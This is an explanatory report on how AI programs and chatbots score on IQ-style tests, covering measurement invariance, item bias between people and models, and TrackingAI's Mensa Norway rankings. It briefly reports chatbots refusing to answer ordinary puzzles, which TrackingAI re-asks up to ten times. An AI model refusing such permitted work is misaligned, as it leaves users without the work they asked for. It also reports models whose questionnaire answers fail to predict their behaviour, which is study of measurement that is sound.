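The two programs suggest that items with more rules are harder because finding each rule takes another round of comparisons, during which the person has to remember which features they have already accounted for. Among the twelve students, the number of rules (leaving out constants) explained 57 percent of the variation in error rates between items. The students got about 16 percent of the one-rule items wrong, and 59 percent of those with three or four rules.

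However, many of the items with several rules also had figures that were easy to pair wrongly, or involved the distribution of two values. With only 32 classifiable items, it's hard to separate these causes. Carpenter and colleagues therefore changed BETTERAVEN's memory and left the items as they were. It solved 4 fewer items when it could hold only five rules before losing track of its goals, 8 fewer with room for four, and 11 fewer with room for three. The experiment shows that a limited memory is enough to produce this kind of failure, though it can't show that people fail for the same reason.

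In a separate experiment, Carpenter and colleagues had 45 students take Raven's test and solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They taught the students a strategy for the puzzle beforehand, so the students had little to discover and mainly had to keep track of goals within goals. Errors on the two tasks correlated at 0.77.

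That figure alone is not very strong evidence, since scores on most mental tests correlate with each other. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence. Students with low Raven scores made significantly more errors than those with high scores on moves that required new goals, while both groups made few errors on moves that required none. One would expect this pattern if Raven's test depends on managing goals in memory, but a general tendency to do well on tests would not by itself predict it.

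### Evidence that a program works as people do

Test-takers with the same total score can have very different abilities. Two test-takers who each solve 23 of 34 items may have as few as 12 solved items in common (23 + 23 − 34 = 12). For the same reason, researchers could learn little about how people answer IQ tests from the Perl program's average scores. To show that a program solves items the way people do, researchers need to compare the items it fails, the rules it finds and the time it takes with those of people.

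FAIRAVEN tended to fail the items that students failed, with a correlation of 0.67 between the students' error rate on an item and the program's failure on it. Six students whose total scores were close to the median got 17 percent of the easier items and 70 percent of the harder ones wrong, while FAIRAVEN got 0 percent and 90 percent wrong. The program divides easy from hard items more sharply than people do because, unlike FAIRAVEN, students sometimes slip on an easy item or get lucky on a hard one.

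Some of this agreement was built in. Carpenter and colleagues left the distribution-of-two-values rule out of FAIRAVEN partly because median students often failed items that used it, so the program's failure on those items is not a successful prediction. They also designed both programs after studying the twelve students, then compared the programs' errors with those same students' errors.

Carpenter and colleagues' comparison of rules is better evidence, because it used other students. Twenty-two people solved items in silence and then explained their answers. The comparison covered the twelve who scored at or above the median and 59 features that varied in the items. For 52 of those features, BETTERAVEN found the rule that appeared most often in the students' explanations.

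BETTERAVEN's timing only partly matched the students'. On items with two rules, students stated the first after about 10 seconds and the second about 10 seconds later, which fits a search for one rule at a time. On items with three rules, the gap grew to about 24 seconds. BETTERAVEN took about 23 processing cycles between rules in both cases, a mismatch that a comparison of totals would have missed. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the program manages its goals too efficiently.

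The programs also had less to do than the students, because they didn't have to read the instructions and they started with a list of possible rules, which the students had to think of themselves. Carpenter and colleagues reply that all the students could describe most of these rules on at least some items, so knowing the rules doesn't explain why some students did better. This is a reasonable defence if the programs are meant to explain differences between students, but it is less convincing if they are meant to explain intelligence, since working out what kind of rule to look for is a large part of dealing with a new problem.

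Researchers can also test a model by teaching its steps to people. Holzman and colleagues gave children about four half-hour lessons on two steps in the letter-series program, finding relations and finding the length of the repeating group. The children's errors fell by 32 percent, compared with 13 percent for children who had no lessons. In a second experiment, fifth-graders improved about as much by taking the test four times without lessons, while third-graders did not improve at all. The lessons therefore seem to have given younger children something that practice did not. But people can benefit from a method they would never have used on their own, so a successful lesson doesn't prove that the program describes how they normally think.

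### Thirty programs with different aims

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reviewed roughly thirty programs and found that researchers had four purposes: to advance AI with challenging problems, to evaluate AI systems, to understand the tests, including why some items are harder than others, and to understand human intelligence. Half of the programs had appeared since 2011, and most were aimed at general principles of intelligence that need not match how people solve the items.

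A program can teach us about people even if its makers didn't design it to imitate them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think agreement with human results is especially interesting from such a program, presumably because nobody designed it to produce that agreement. They add that systematic disagreement can be informative too. For instance, if a program solved long series as easily as short ones, researchers would have a reason to look at what people have to remember that the program doesn't.

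The "big switch" design, with its separate solver for each kind of item, is also a problem for studying people. Even if each solver were a good model of how people handle one kind of item, the collection would not explain why people who do well on matrices also tend to do well on number series, because the solvers have nothing in common. Carpenter and colleagues say this is because both tasks require people to manage goals in memory. They cite research in which the series that put the most load on memory also best separated bright children from average ones.

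A program that solves harder items isn't necessarily a better theory. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that focusing on the hardest items may lead programmers to write even more specialised programs.

### Options that give the answer away

Programs can also reveal a flaw in a test item. Whoever writes a multiple-choice item has to invent wrong options that look plausible. In Raven's test, some wrong options satisfy one rule and break the others, so a person who has noticed only that the missing shape must be a square might choose a square with the wrong line.

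Making each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer is a sensible way to catch incomplete reasoning, but it can leave a clue. Suppose the right answer is a square with a dark, slanting line. Of the seven wrong options, three have a different shape, two have a line that isn't dark and two have a line at another angle. Then five of the eight options contain a square, six have a dark line and six have a line at the same angle as the right answer. Anyone who picks the most common value of each feature gets the right answer without looking at the matrix.

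Clues in the answer options become a greater danger when computers produce items in bulk. Yang and Kunda report that test developers increasingly use algorithms to generate matrix items for large-scale or repeated testing, and that researchers use such items for programs that learn from examples. These programs may pick up any pattern that predicts the marked answer, including a clue in the options. Researchers can check for this by training a program on the options alone. With eight options, guessing gives an average score of 12.5 percent. If the program does clearly better than that on new items, the options contain information about the answer, and a high score on the full items no longer shows that a program found the rules.

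People also look to the answer options for help. Carpenter and colleagues note that low scorers tend to look at the options early and eliminate some, while high scorers usually work out the answer first. They cite a study of 425 US Navy recruits that used training to discourage such shortcuts. The correlation between Raven's test and a broad aptitude test rose from 0.08 to 0.43 among low scorers and did not change among high scorers. The same items can therefore measure different things in people who answer them in different ways.

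### Could a language model replace people in item trials?

A language model, an AI system that produces text, might save test developers some of the work of trying out new items on people. Developers could have the model answer the items and treat its errors as a sign of difficulty, or ask it to estimate how many people would fail each one.

Using the model's own errors works only if the same items are hard for it and for people. Research on letter-string analogies, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqr change to?", gives some reason to doubt this. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) summarises several studies. A 2023 study found that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, did better than college students. Lewis and Mitchell found in 2025 that GPT models got about 60 percent right, somewhat below the adults they tested. GPT-3 did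 worse when the researchers shuffled the alphabet, and GPT models had great difficulty when symbols replaced the letters.

Yet the rule behind the item is the same in all these versions. In Simon and Kotovsky's account of letter series, the length of the rule should affect difficulty most, so changing the alphabet should matter less. A developer who relied on those GPT models might therefore have overestimated how hard the symbol items are for people.

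Those models are old, and newer ones may solve the items in any alphabet. That would not make them better substitutes for people, because a model that solves every item makes no errors that could be used to rank the items by difficulty. A developer would then have to prompt the model to estimate how hard each item is for people. The estimate could be good even if the model solves items in a completely different way, because it can predict people's errors without making the same ones.

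Such an estimate should be compared with simpler methods. Counting the characters in Kotovsky and Simon's rules gave correlations of about 0.8 with the number of errors. Testing a dozen volunteers costs little and may work even better. On 27 of the Raven items, the error rates of Carpenter and colleagues' twelve students correlated at 0.91 with those of the 2,256 British adults. However, those items ranged from very easy to very hard, which makes them easier to rank than a typical batch of new ones.

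## When may a test made for one group be used on another?

A test developer who uses a language model in place of people assumes that the same items are hard for both. Anyone who converts a chatbot's answers into an IQ also assumes that a right answer is as good a sign of ability in a chatbot as in a person. Psychologists faced this kind of problem long before chatbots existed, whenever they gave a test made for one group of people to another, and they deal with it by checking for measurement invariance.

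### The definition and the model behind it

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave a definition that psychologists still use. Let X be a test-taker's answer to an item, t the test-taker's level of the latent trait, and g the group. The item is measurement invariant if

F(X | t, g) = F(X | t)

for all values of X, t and g. Here F is the distribution of answers, that is, how likely each possible answer is. As Wu, Li and Zumbo explain, the probability of an observed score, given someone's true score, must stay the same when one also takes the person's group into account.

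The groups do not need to be equally able. Adults know more words than ten-year-olds, but a vocabulary test can still be invariant between them if an adult and a ten-year-old with equally good vocabularies have the same chance of answering each item correctly. Small print would break invariance between people with good and poor eyesight, because eyesight would affect the answers even among people with equal vocabularies. Meredith argued that items are probably biased because a further latent variable, irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure, affects the answers. A matrix puzzle could be biased in the same way against a chatbot that reads pictures badly.

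To check for invariance, researchers usually assume a simple model of how the trait produces the answer:

X = a + b·t + e

The intercept a is the average answer of test-takers with t = 0. The loading b is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The noise e covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a lucky guess, and averages zero. Nobody can observe t directly, so researchers estimate a, b and the spread of e in each group from how answers to many items vary together, then compare the results.

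### What each level of invariance allows

Researchers usually test four conditions in order. Each one includes those above it in the table.

| What is the same in both groups | Usual name | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: which items go with which trait | Configural | Which traits the test distinguishes, but no scores |
| Loadings (b) | Metric or weak | Differences within one group with differences within the other |
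| Intercepts (a) | Scalar or strong | The groups' average levels of the trait |
| Noise (the spread of e) | Strict | Individuals from different groups, for example at a pass mark |

Suppose a subtest has a maximum of 10 points and people's scores follow X = 5 + 2t + e, where t is ability in standard deviations from the mean and e is error. An examiner who sees a score of 7 calculates (7 − 5)/2 = 1 and reports an ability one standard deviation above the mean, or 115 on the IQ scale.

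This calculation can go wrong for machines if their loading or intercept differs from the one the examiner assumes. If their loading is 1 instead of 2, two machines one standard deviation apart in ability differ by only one point on the test, and the examiner takes them to be half a standard deviation apart. If their loading is the same but their intercept is 7, every machine's IQ comes out 15 points too high, so a machine of average ability gets 115. In both cases, the examiner would still rank the machines correctly against one another.

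When scores are noisier in one group than in another, test-takers of equal ability can have different chances of passing. Suppose the pass mark is 7, and people and machines of average ability both score 5 on average. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for people and 3 for machines, such a person passes about 2 percent of the time and such a machine about 25 percent. Meredith argued for this reason that fairness in hiring and admissions requires strict invariance.

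Saying that a chatbot has an IQ of 120 requires at least equal loadings and equal intercepts. Adding the usual margin of error of about five points also requires equal noise, because that margin comes from the noise in people's scores.

A test can still support a comparison between two groups when a few of its items work differently in each. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) compares mood ratings from Minnesota and China and accepts either full or partial invariance as the basis for a common scale. Under partial invariance, some items work the same way in both groups and link the two scales, while the others may differ.

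### Equal totals from unequal items

Psychologists also look for bias one item at a time. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), this research began in the late 1960s with studies of race, social class and test items, and in 1979 Scheuneman defined an unbiased item as one that people of the same ability are equally likely to solve, whatever their group. An item that fails this condition shows differential item functioning.

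Take a test with one number series and one picture puzzle, and a person and a machine with the same level of the trait.

| | Chance on the series | Chance on the picture | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The expected totals are equal, yet both items function differently for the two test-takers. Nobody could discover this from the average totals.

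Equal totals also depend on the mix of items. On a test with 20 series and 10 pictures, the expected scores would be 15 for the person and 19 for the machine. With 10 series and 20 pictures, the person's expected score would still be 15, but the machine's would be only 11. A test developer could therefore put the machine above or below the person by changing only the mix.

The example takes for granted that the two have the same level of the trait, which is the hardest thing to establish. A common model for items that are simply right or wrong gives the chance of success as

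1/(1 + e^(d − t))

where d is the item's difficulty and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 0.5. When ability is 2.2 units higher, the chance is 0.9, and when it is 2.2 units lower, the chance is 0.1.

Three explanations fit the machine's results equally well. The machine may have the same ability as the person, with the series item 2.2 units easier for it than for the person and the picture item 2.2 units harder. It may be 2.2 units more able than the person, with the picture item 4.4 units harder for it. Or it may be 2.2 units less able, with the series item 4.4 units easier for it. Choosing between these explanations requires deciding which items to trust as a common yardstick. It's also possible that no single trait describes the machine, and that its ability with series has little to do with its ability with pictures.

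When a test is used on different groups of people, researchers usually check an item for bias by comparing it with the rest of the test, as *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* notes. This works well enough when one or two items in fifty are biased, but badly when a large share of them may be.

### Tests across generations, languages and species

If IQ tests were invariant across generations, the Flynn effect would mean that the abilities behind the scores had risen. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked five intelligence tests in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* and found that they were not invariant, so gains in those abilities could not fully explain the gains in scores.

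In an invented example of such a failure, general ability rises by half a standard deviation between two generations. Scores on a subtest with a loading of 0.8 should then rise by 0.4 standard deviations, and scores on one with a loading of 0.4 by 0.2. If the second subtest rises by 0.6 instead, the extra 0.4 must have another cause. Perhaps schools started to set puzzles of that kind. In the model, the subtest's intercept has gone up, so people from different generations with the same raw score may differ in ability.

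New norms rank each person correctly among contemporaries, but they can't show which generation is more able. Some later studies of German-speaking samples did find invariance over time, so it doesn't fail for every test and period. But if invariance can fail between two generations of people, who usually speak the same language and take the test in much the same way, there is little reason to presume it between people and chatbots.

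Translation causes a similar problem. An easy English word may translate into a rare word in another language, which makes the item harder for people whose vocabularies are just as good. The American testing standards therefore require new evidence for interpreting scores on a translated test.

Translation may also change how items work for language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) covers a set of mathematics problems in several languages, among other tests. It reports each item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones and corresponds to the loading b. The estimates for different languages correlated at only 0.10 on average, and at slightly below zero for English and Japanese. The paper attributes this to the wording of the items in each language. Random error in the estimates would also lower the correlations,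 so the true agreement may be higher.

Animals are an extreme case. A crow can't read a vocabulary item, so a zero on the Wechsler scales would show nothing about its intelligence. Researchers therefore design new tests that suit the species and its senses, and they don't convert the results into human IQs.

### What a check on AI systems would need

To check whether a test is invariant between people and AI systems, researchers would need:

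1. A defined population of AI systems, just as the WAIS-5 has a defined population of adults in the United States.
2. Enough independent members of that population to estimate loadings, intercepts and noise.
3. The answers to individual items, because totals can hide opposite biases.
4. Comparable administration conditions for both groups, so that a difference in scores doesn't come from the way the test was given.
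5. An outside criterion, meaning some other performance that the scores ought to predict in both groups.

The first two are the hardest to meet. Machines still have no norm group, although there are now thousands of language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count about 4,500 on one public leaderboard, but many are modified copies of a few originals. Models from different companies also share much of their training data. A sample of models may therefore consist largely of close relatives, unlike a norm group of people, which contains few.

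It isn't clear what counts as one test-taker when the subject is an AI model. A researcher can treat each model as an individual, or treat a single model as a population by running it many times or instructing it to play many characters. Sühr and colleagues complain that researchers tend to make this choice ad hoc.

Running the same model many times produces plenty of answer sheets but little information about AI systems in general. Let r be the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between models rather than between runs of the same model. Then n runs of one model are worth about

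n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent test-takers. If r is 0.9 (an invented figure), 20 runs are worth 20/18.1, or about 1.1. Six models with 20 runs each would fill 120 answer sheets and still amount to fewer than seven independent test-takers. The WAIS-5's norm group has 2,020.

The population of AI models also changes quickly. Norms for people go out of date over decades, but a norm group of last year's models might already be obsolete. Sühr and colleagues suggest that if no stable population exists, researchers may need measurement methods that don't require one.

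Small changes in how a test is given can alter a model's answers, even when people would hardly notice them. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reversed the order of the answer options on three attitude questionnaires. On one of them, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept its original answer only 19 percent of the time.

### Comparing people and models item by item

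Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for biased items in two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They believe theirs is the first study to apply this analysis to chatbots' answers. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times.

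For each item, the researchers fitted the equation

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the number of other items the test-taker got right, and it serves as the measure of ability. G is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If β₂ isn't zero, the item is easier or harder for chatbots than for people with the same R, much as if the intercept differed. If β₃ isn't zero, this gap varies with ability, as it would if the loadings differed.

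The chemistry results resemble the example with the series and the picture. Averaged over the 22 items, the students got 71 percent right and the chatbots 76 percent. On individual items they were far apart:

| Chemistry item | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

The method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance exam items. In both tests, some flagged items favoured the chatbots and others favoured people. Zeinfeld and colleagues then replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times to see how often the method raised false alarms. It flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged a few items that were only weakly related to the rest of the test, including one of the original ten. Most of the original flags are therefore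 unlikely to be due to chance.

Two chemistry experts examined the flagged items. They thought the chatbots did well on items that required applying a rule consistently, such as tracking a concentration through several steps, and badly on diagrams of particles and subtle wording. But the experts already knew which items had favoured the chatbots and did not examine the unflagged items for comparison, so their explanations are reasonable guesses that still need testing.

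The study has weaknesses that any similar study would struggle to avoid. Its 120 answer sheets come from only six chatbots, and the older and newer chatbots form two separate clusters of scores, so they are hardly one group. The newer ones may have been trained on the items, and an item can then look easy for chatbots in general when only a few have memorized it. The study also measures ability by scores on the rest of the test, but almost half of the chemistry items are suspect. So it gives good evidence that these items work differently for people and for these chatbots, but it can't show how able the chatbots are on the human scale.

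In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) compared vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks were closer to those in an intelligence test and included matrix puzzles, vocabulary, mathematics and mental rotation (deciding which of two shapes is a turned version of a third). Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the order of the options varied.

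Tasks that were hard for the children also tended to be hard for larger models. Within a task, however, an item's difficulty for children usually had only a small positive correlation with its difficulty for a model. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, but the reverse was true for the models. Relative to the models, children were better at addition and worse at fractions.

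A low correlation doesn't always mean that an item works differently for the two groups. All the models scored close to chance on mental rotation, and guessing does not show which items are harder. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every mathematics item in the comparison, so Tan and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for them. Such comparisons will need harder items as systems improve.

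Difficulty for people and difficulty for models also correlate only weakly on school and competition problems. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models and found a rank correlation of 0.34 with difficulty levels assigned by people. The correlation fell to 0.28 when the estimates came from 11 models of a single family. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that most human measures of difficulty correlate weakly with difficulty for models. Both papers measure human difficulty by people's ratings or by features such as the number of reasoning steps, which may differ from the share of people who answer incorrectly.

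Asking models to predict what people will find hard has not worked much better. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with actual human difficulty at 0.44, and those of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The models agreed with each other more than with the human results, so agreement among several models should not be treated as independent confirmation.

None of these studies fits the full model, with its loadings, intercepts and noise, to both people and machines. But they show enough disagreement between items that nobody can assume invariance. Raven's matrices or number series might show less disagreement than chemistry questions, and advocates of IQ scores for chatbots could support that claim by publishing the chatbots' answers item by item.

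### Scores that should predict behaviour

Researchers can also test an interpretation against an outside criterion. Jung and colleagues gave 17 language models three questionnaires made for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise people with moral dilemmas.

Jung and colleagues found that the models' questionnaire scores did not predict what the models did, and for sexism and racism the correlations between score and behaviour were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score yet filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a managerial job. The models' scores on the sexism and racism questionnaires did correlate with each other, at 0.47, and people with more sexist attitudes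 also tend to have more racist ones. The questionnaires therefore seemed to work when they were compared only with each other.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers responses a model learned in safety training, while a request for a letter does not. If so, the questionnaires partly measure how well a model detects a sensitive question. Among people, however, scores on these questionnaires have some connection with behaviour.

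The numbers are rough. Even with 17 independent test-takers, a correlation of 0.47 would have a 95 percent interval from about zero to nearly 0.8, and these models are not independent, since four are sizes of Gemma 3 and four are sizes of Qwen 2.5. The researchers also used only one practical task for each attitude, and another way of scoring the letters might have given a different result.

The findings do not transfer directly to intelligence tests, because a questionnaire relies on test-takers' descriptions of their own attitudes, which may be false, whereas a matrix item records whether they solved a problem. Still, the study shows that correlations between tests can look the same in models as in people even when the models' scores are not linked to their behaviour. A model's high IQ score could likewise fail to predict what it predicts in people, such as learning an unfamiliar job quickly.

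### Is it an error to read a trait from a human test?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specific to AI. They argue that treating an AI system's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing one is measuring. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

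Their first reason is that the test's loadings and intercepts come from a human sample to which the system does not belong, so they may not apply to it. Their second is that the trait may not carry over, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives. The trait might still not carry over even if the loadings were identical.

Their own data come from a 60-item personality questionnaire, which they gave 100 times to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. One item is about whether the test-taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36 percent, of the variation in answers. Across the 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6 percent.

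This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a loading describes how answers change as the trait varies between test-takers. If GPT-4 has one fixed level of open-mindedness, its 100 runs differ only by noise. A single person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might produce equally odd loadings. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute, but add that invariance also failed when they created variation by giving the model different characters to play.

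*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises other studies that found similar problems. In these, language models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, or gave more flattering answers as a questionnaire went on. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports some positive results. It compares people with "digital twins", models that are given information about a real person and answer as that person would. For some models and kinds of information, the twins' answers had the same structure as the people's, but for others some items did not fit. Having the same structure is the lowest level of invariance, and the result concerns how well a model imitates people rather than any personality of its own.

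Sühr and colleagues also object that many comparisons were almost certain to find that models resemble people. On a five-point personality scale, people's averages lie near the middle. A model that always picks the same option will also average near the middle, because typically half of the items are worded in the opposite direction. So an average close to people's is not evidence that the model has a human-like personality.

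That objection is much weaker for intelligence tests. On matrix items with eight options, picking the same option every time gets about one in eight right, so a system needs some way of finding the answers to reach an average human score. It is still unknown whether that method would also help the system with other tasks, as a person's usually does.

A researcher who reports an IQ for a chatbot makes a claim without the support it needs, but the evidence doesn't justify calling the claim an "error". It might still turn out to be roughly right for some system and some test. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that nobody can prove that language models lack personality.

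### Comparing accuracy without claiming a trait

A test does not have to be invariant to show which test-taker solved more of its problems. If a chatbot solves 30 items and a person solves 25, the chatbot did better on those items. Sühr and colleagues largely accept this. They criticize people who interpret scores as measurements, and they exempt leaderboards that simply rank models.

They also discuss the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's case for such rankings. He argues that shared benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because researchers are free to try any method that improves the score. The rankings can also be surprisingly stable. When Recht and others rebuilt the test sets of two well-known photograph collections in 2019, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same.

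The reply works for the exact items in the test. Most people want to conclude something broader, which requires further assumptions. For instance, a total score depends on how many items of each kind the test contains. MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If model A gets 90 percent of the law questions and 60 percent of the chemistry questions right, and model B gets 80 and 90 percent, A leads by 86 percent to 81 over all these questions. If each subject counts equally, B leads by 85 percent to 75. Both results are correct, but neither shows which model is more capable in general.

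Models that keep the same order among themselves from one test to another may still change rank against people. Sühr and colleagues point to research in which rankings held up only among models trained on the same data. People are trained very differently from any model, so a chatbot that outscores most people on one set of puzzles may score below them on a slightly different set, as the machine in the example did when pictures replaced some of the series.

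The further a conclusion goes beyond the test items, the more invariance it requires. An employer who wants a chatbot to continue number series can give it number series and count the right answers. If the employer concludes from those answers that the chatbot can also read charts, they are relying on a correlation found among people, and would do better to test it on charts.

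## What do chatbots' scores on the Mensa Norway test show?

News reports about a chatbot's IQ often rely on one website, TrackingAI, which gives chatbots a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. In April 2026 the top score in its ranking was 145, which about one person in 741 would reach on a bell curve. Concluding that a chatbot would rank that high among people requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in chatbots and people. Nobody has established this for the Mensa Norway test. The scores may still be useful for comparing chatbots with each other and tracking their progress.

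### How a chatbot takes the test

Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* consists of 35 matrix puzzles with six options each. People have 25 minutes, or about 43 seconds per puzzle. Each right answer earns one point and wrong answers lose no points, so Mensa Norway advises people to guess when they are unsure. The result is an IQ between 85 and 145. Mensa Norway describes it as an indication of ability, not a substitute for a professional test.

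In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Maxim Lott of TrackingAI reports that chatbots all failed matrix tests when he showed them the puzzles as pictures. But he noticed that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a puzzle after misreading the picture. To separate "bad thinking" from "bad vision", he described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could draw it. ChatGPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85.

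Mensa Norway gives no score below 85. Lott noticed that each right answer near the bottom of the scale was worth 3 points, so he subtracted 3 for every answer short of 13. Someone who picks letters at random gets 35/6, or about 5.83, puzzles right on average, and therefore an IQ of

85 − 3 × (13 − 5.83) ≈ 63.5

Lott tells his readers to treat 63.5 as the baseline. In the 2025 ranking, the picture version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 63, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026). This means the chatbot did no better than guessing, whereas an IQ of 63 in a person could point to an intellectual disability.

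TrackingAI still uses both forms of the test. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains that systems without vision get the descriptions and systems with vision get the original pictures. If a chatbot refuses to answer, TrackingAI may repeat the question up to ten times, and it counts the latest answer. These repeats don't let a chatbot correct a wrong answer, so they help it less than ten tries at every question would.

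Lott also wrote a second set of puzzles and kept it off the internet. He did this after o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 25 of the 35 Mensa puzzles and people suspected that it had seen them in training. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 kept its lead over other systems on the new puzzles.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Lott announced the first IQ above 100 in March 2024, for Anthropic's Claude 3. A year later, OpenAI's o3 scored 136, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* report the next two records. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* prints the full ranking for April 2026, and ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) gives the offline scores for July.

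| Date | Top system | Mensa Norway test | Offline puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | over 100 | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | – |
| Early April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| April 2026 ranking | GPT-5.4 Pro (pictures) and xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 136 |

GPT-5.6 was the first system to score above 130 on the offline puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came next with 130, and the systems after it scored between about 117 and 123.

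### Too few hard puzzles

Mensa Norway's scale ends at 145, so the scores of 147 and 150 can't come from it. TrackingAI may have extended the scale upwards, as Lott had extended it downwards. At 3 points per answer, 33 right answers are worth 85 + 3 × 20 = 145 and a perfect paper is worth 151, so an average between 34 and 35 right answers would give 150. CryptoSlate adds that 99.96 percent of people would score below 150. That percentage is the share of a bell curve below 150 and doesn't come from comparing the system with people who took this test, because the test never gives anyone a 150.

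Whichever rule TrackingAI used, a system that scored 145 had at most about two puzzles left to solve. This weakens a popular conclusion from the April 2026 ranking, that the leading systems have converged. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, the publisher Visual Capitalist, which charted the ranking, thought this convergence was the main lesson. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) points out that o3 had led by 8 points a year earlier, and infers that the big companies are now advancing in parallel.

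The two leading chatbots may be equally able, but they would also have tied if one were far better, because the test had no harder puzzles to separate them. On the offline puzzles three months later, first and second place were 6 points apart.

### Luck and repeated attempts

Another reason to be cautious about small differences between systems is that a chatbot may answer the same puzzle differently each time. TrackingAI averages a system's seven most recent attempts, but CryptoSlate notes that it published no standard deviation or confidence interval with the o3 scores.

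One can still work out how large the variation could be. Suppose that a system gets 28 of the 35 puzzles right on average and that luck on one puzzle doesn't affect the next. The standard deviation of its score in a single attempt is then at most

√(35 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.4 puzzles

or about 7 IQ points. It is smaller if the system always solves some puzzles and always fails others. Averaging seven attempts divides it by √7, which leaves at most 2.7 points. Two equally good systems could therefore easily end up 4 points apart. In Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), o3 has 135 instead of 136, a change well within this range. The 4 points between first and third place in April 2026 could also be luck, while the 35 points between Grok-4.20 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 110, could not.

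An average score also doesn't show how often a system fails at tasks it can usually do. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test that asks simple everyday questions repeatedly and in several variants. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reports that the best systems solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 answered every attempt and variant correctly. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a system that is right 95 percent of the time has only a 70 percent chance of being right seven times in a row. People also make mistakes on easy questions, so the result would be more informative alongside human results from the same procedure.

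### The same system in words and in pictures

Eight systems appear twice in the April 2026 ranking, once for each form of the test.

| System | Words | Pictures | Words minus pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 | 31 |
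| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 106 | 94 | 12 |
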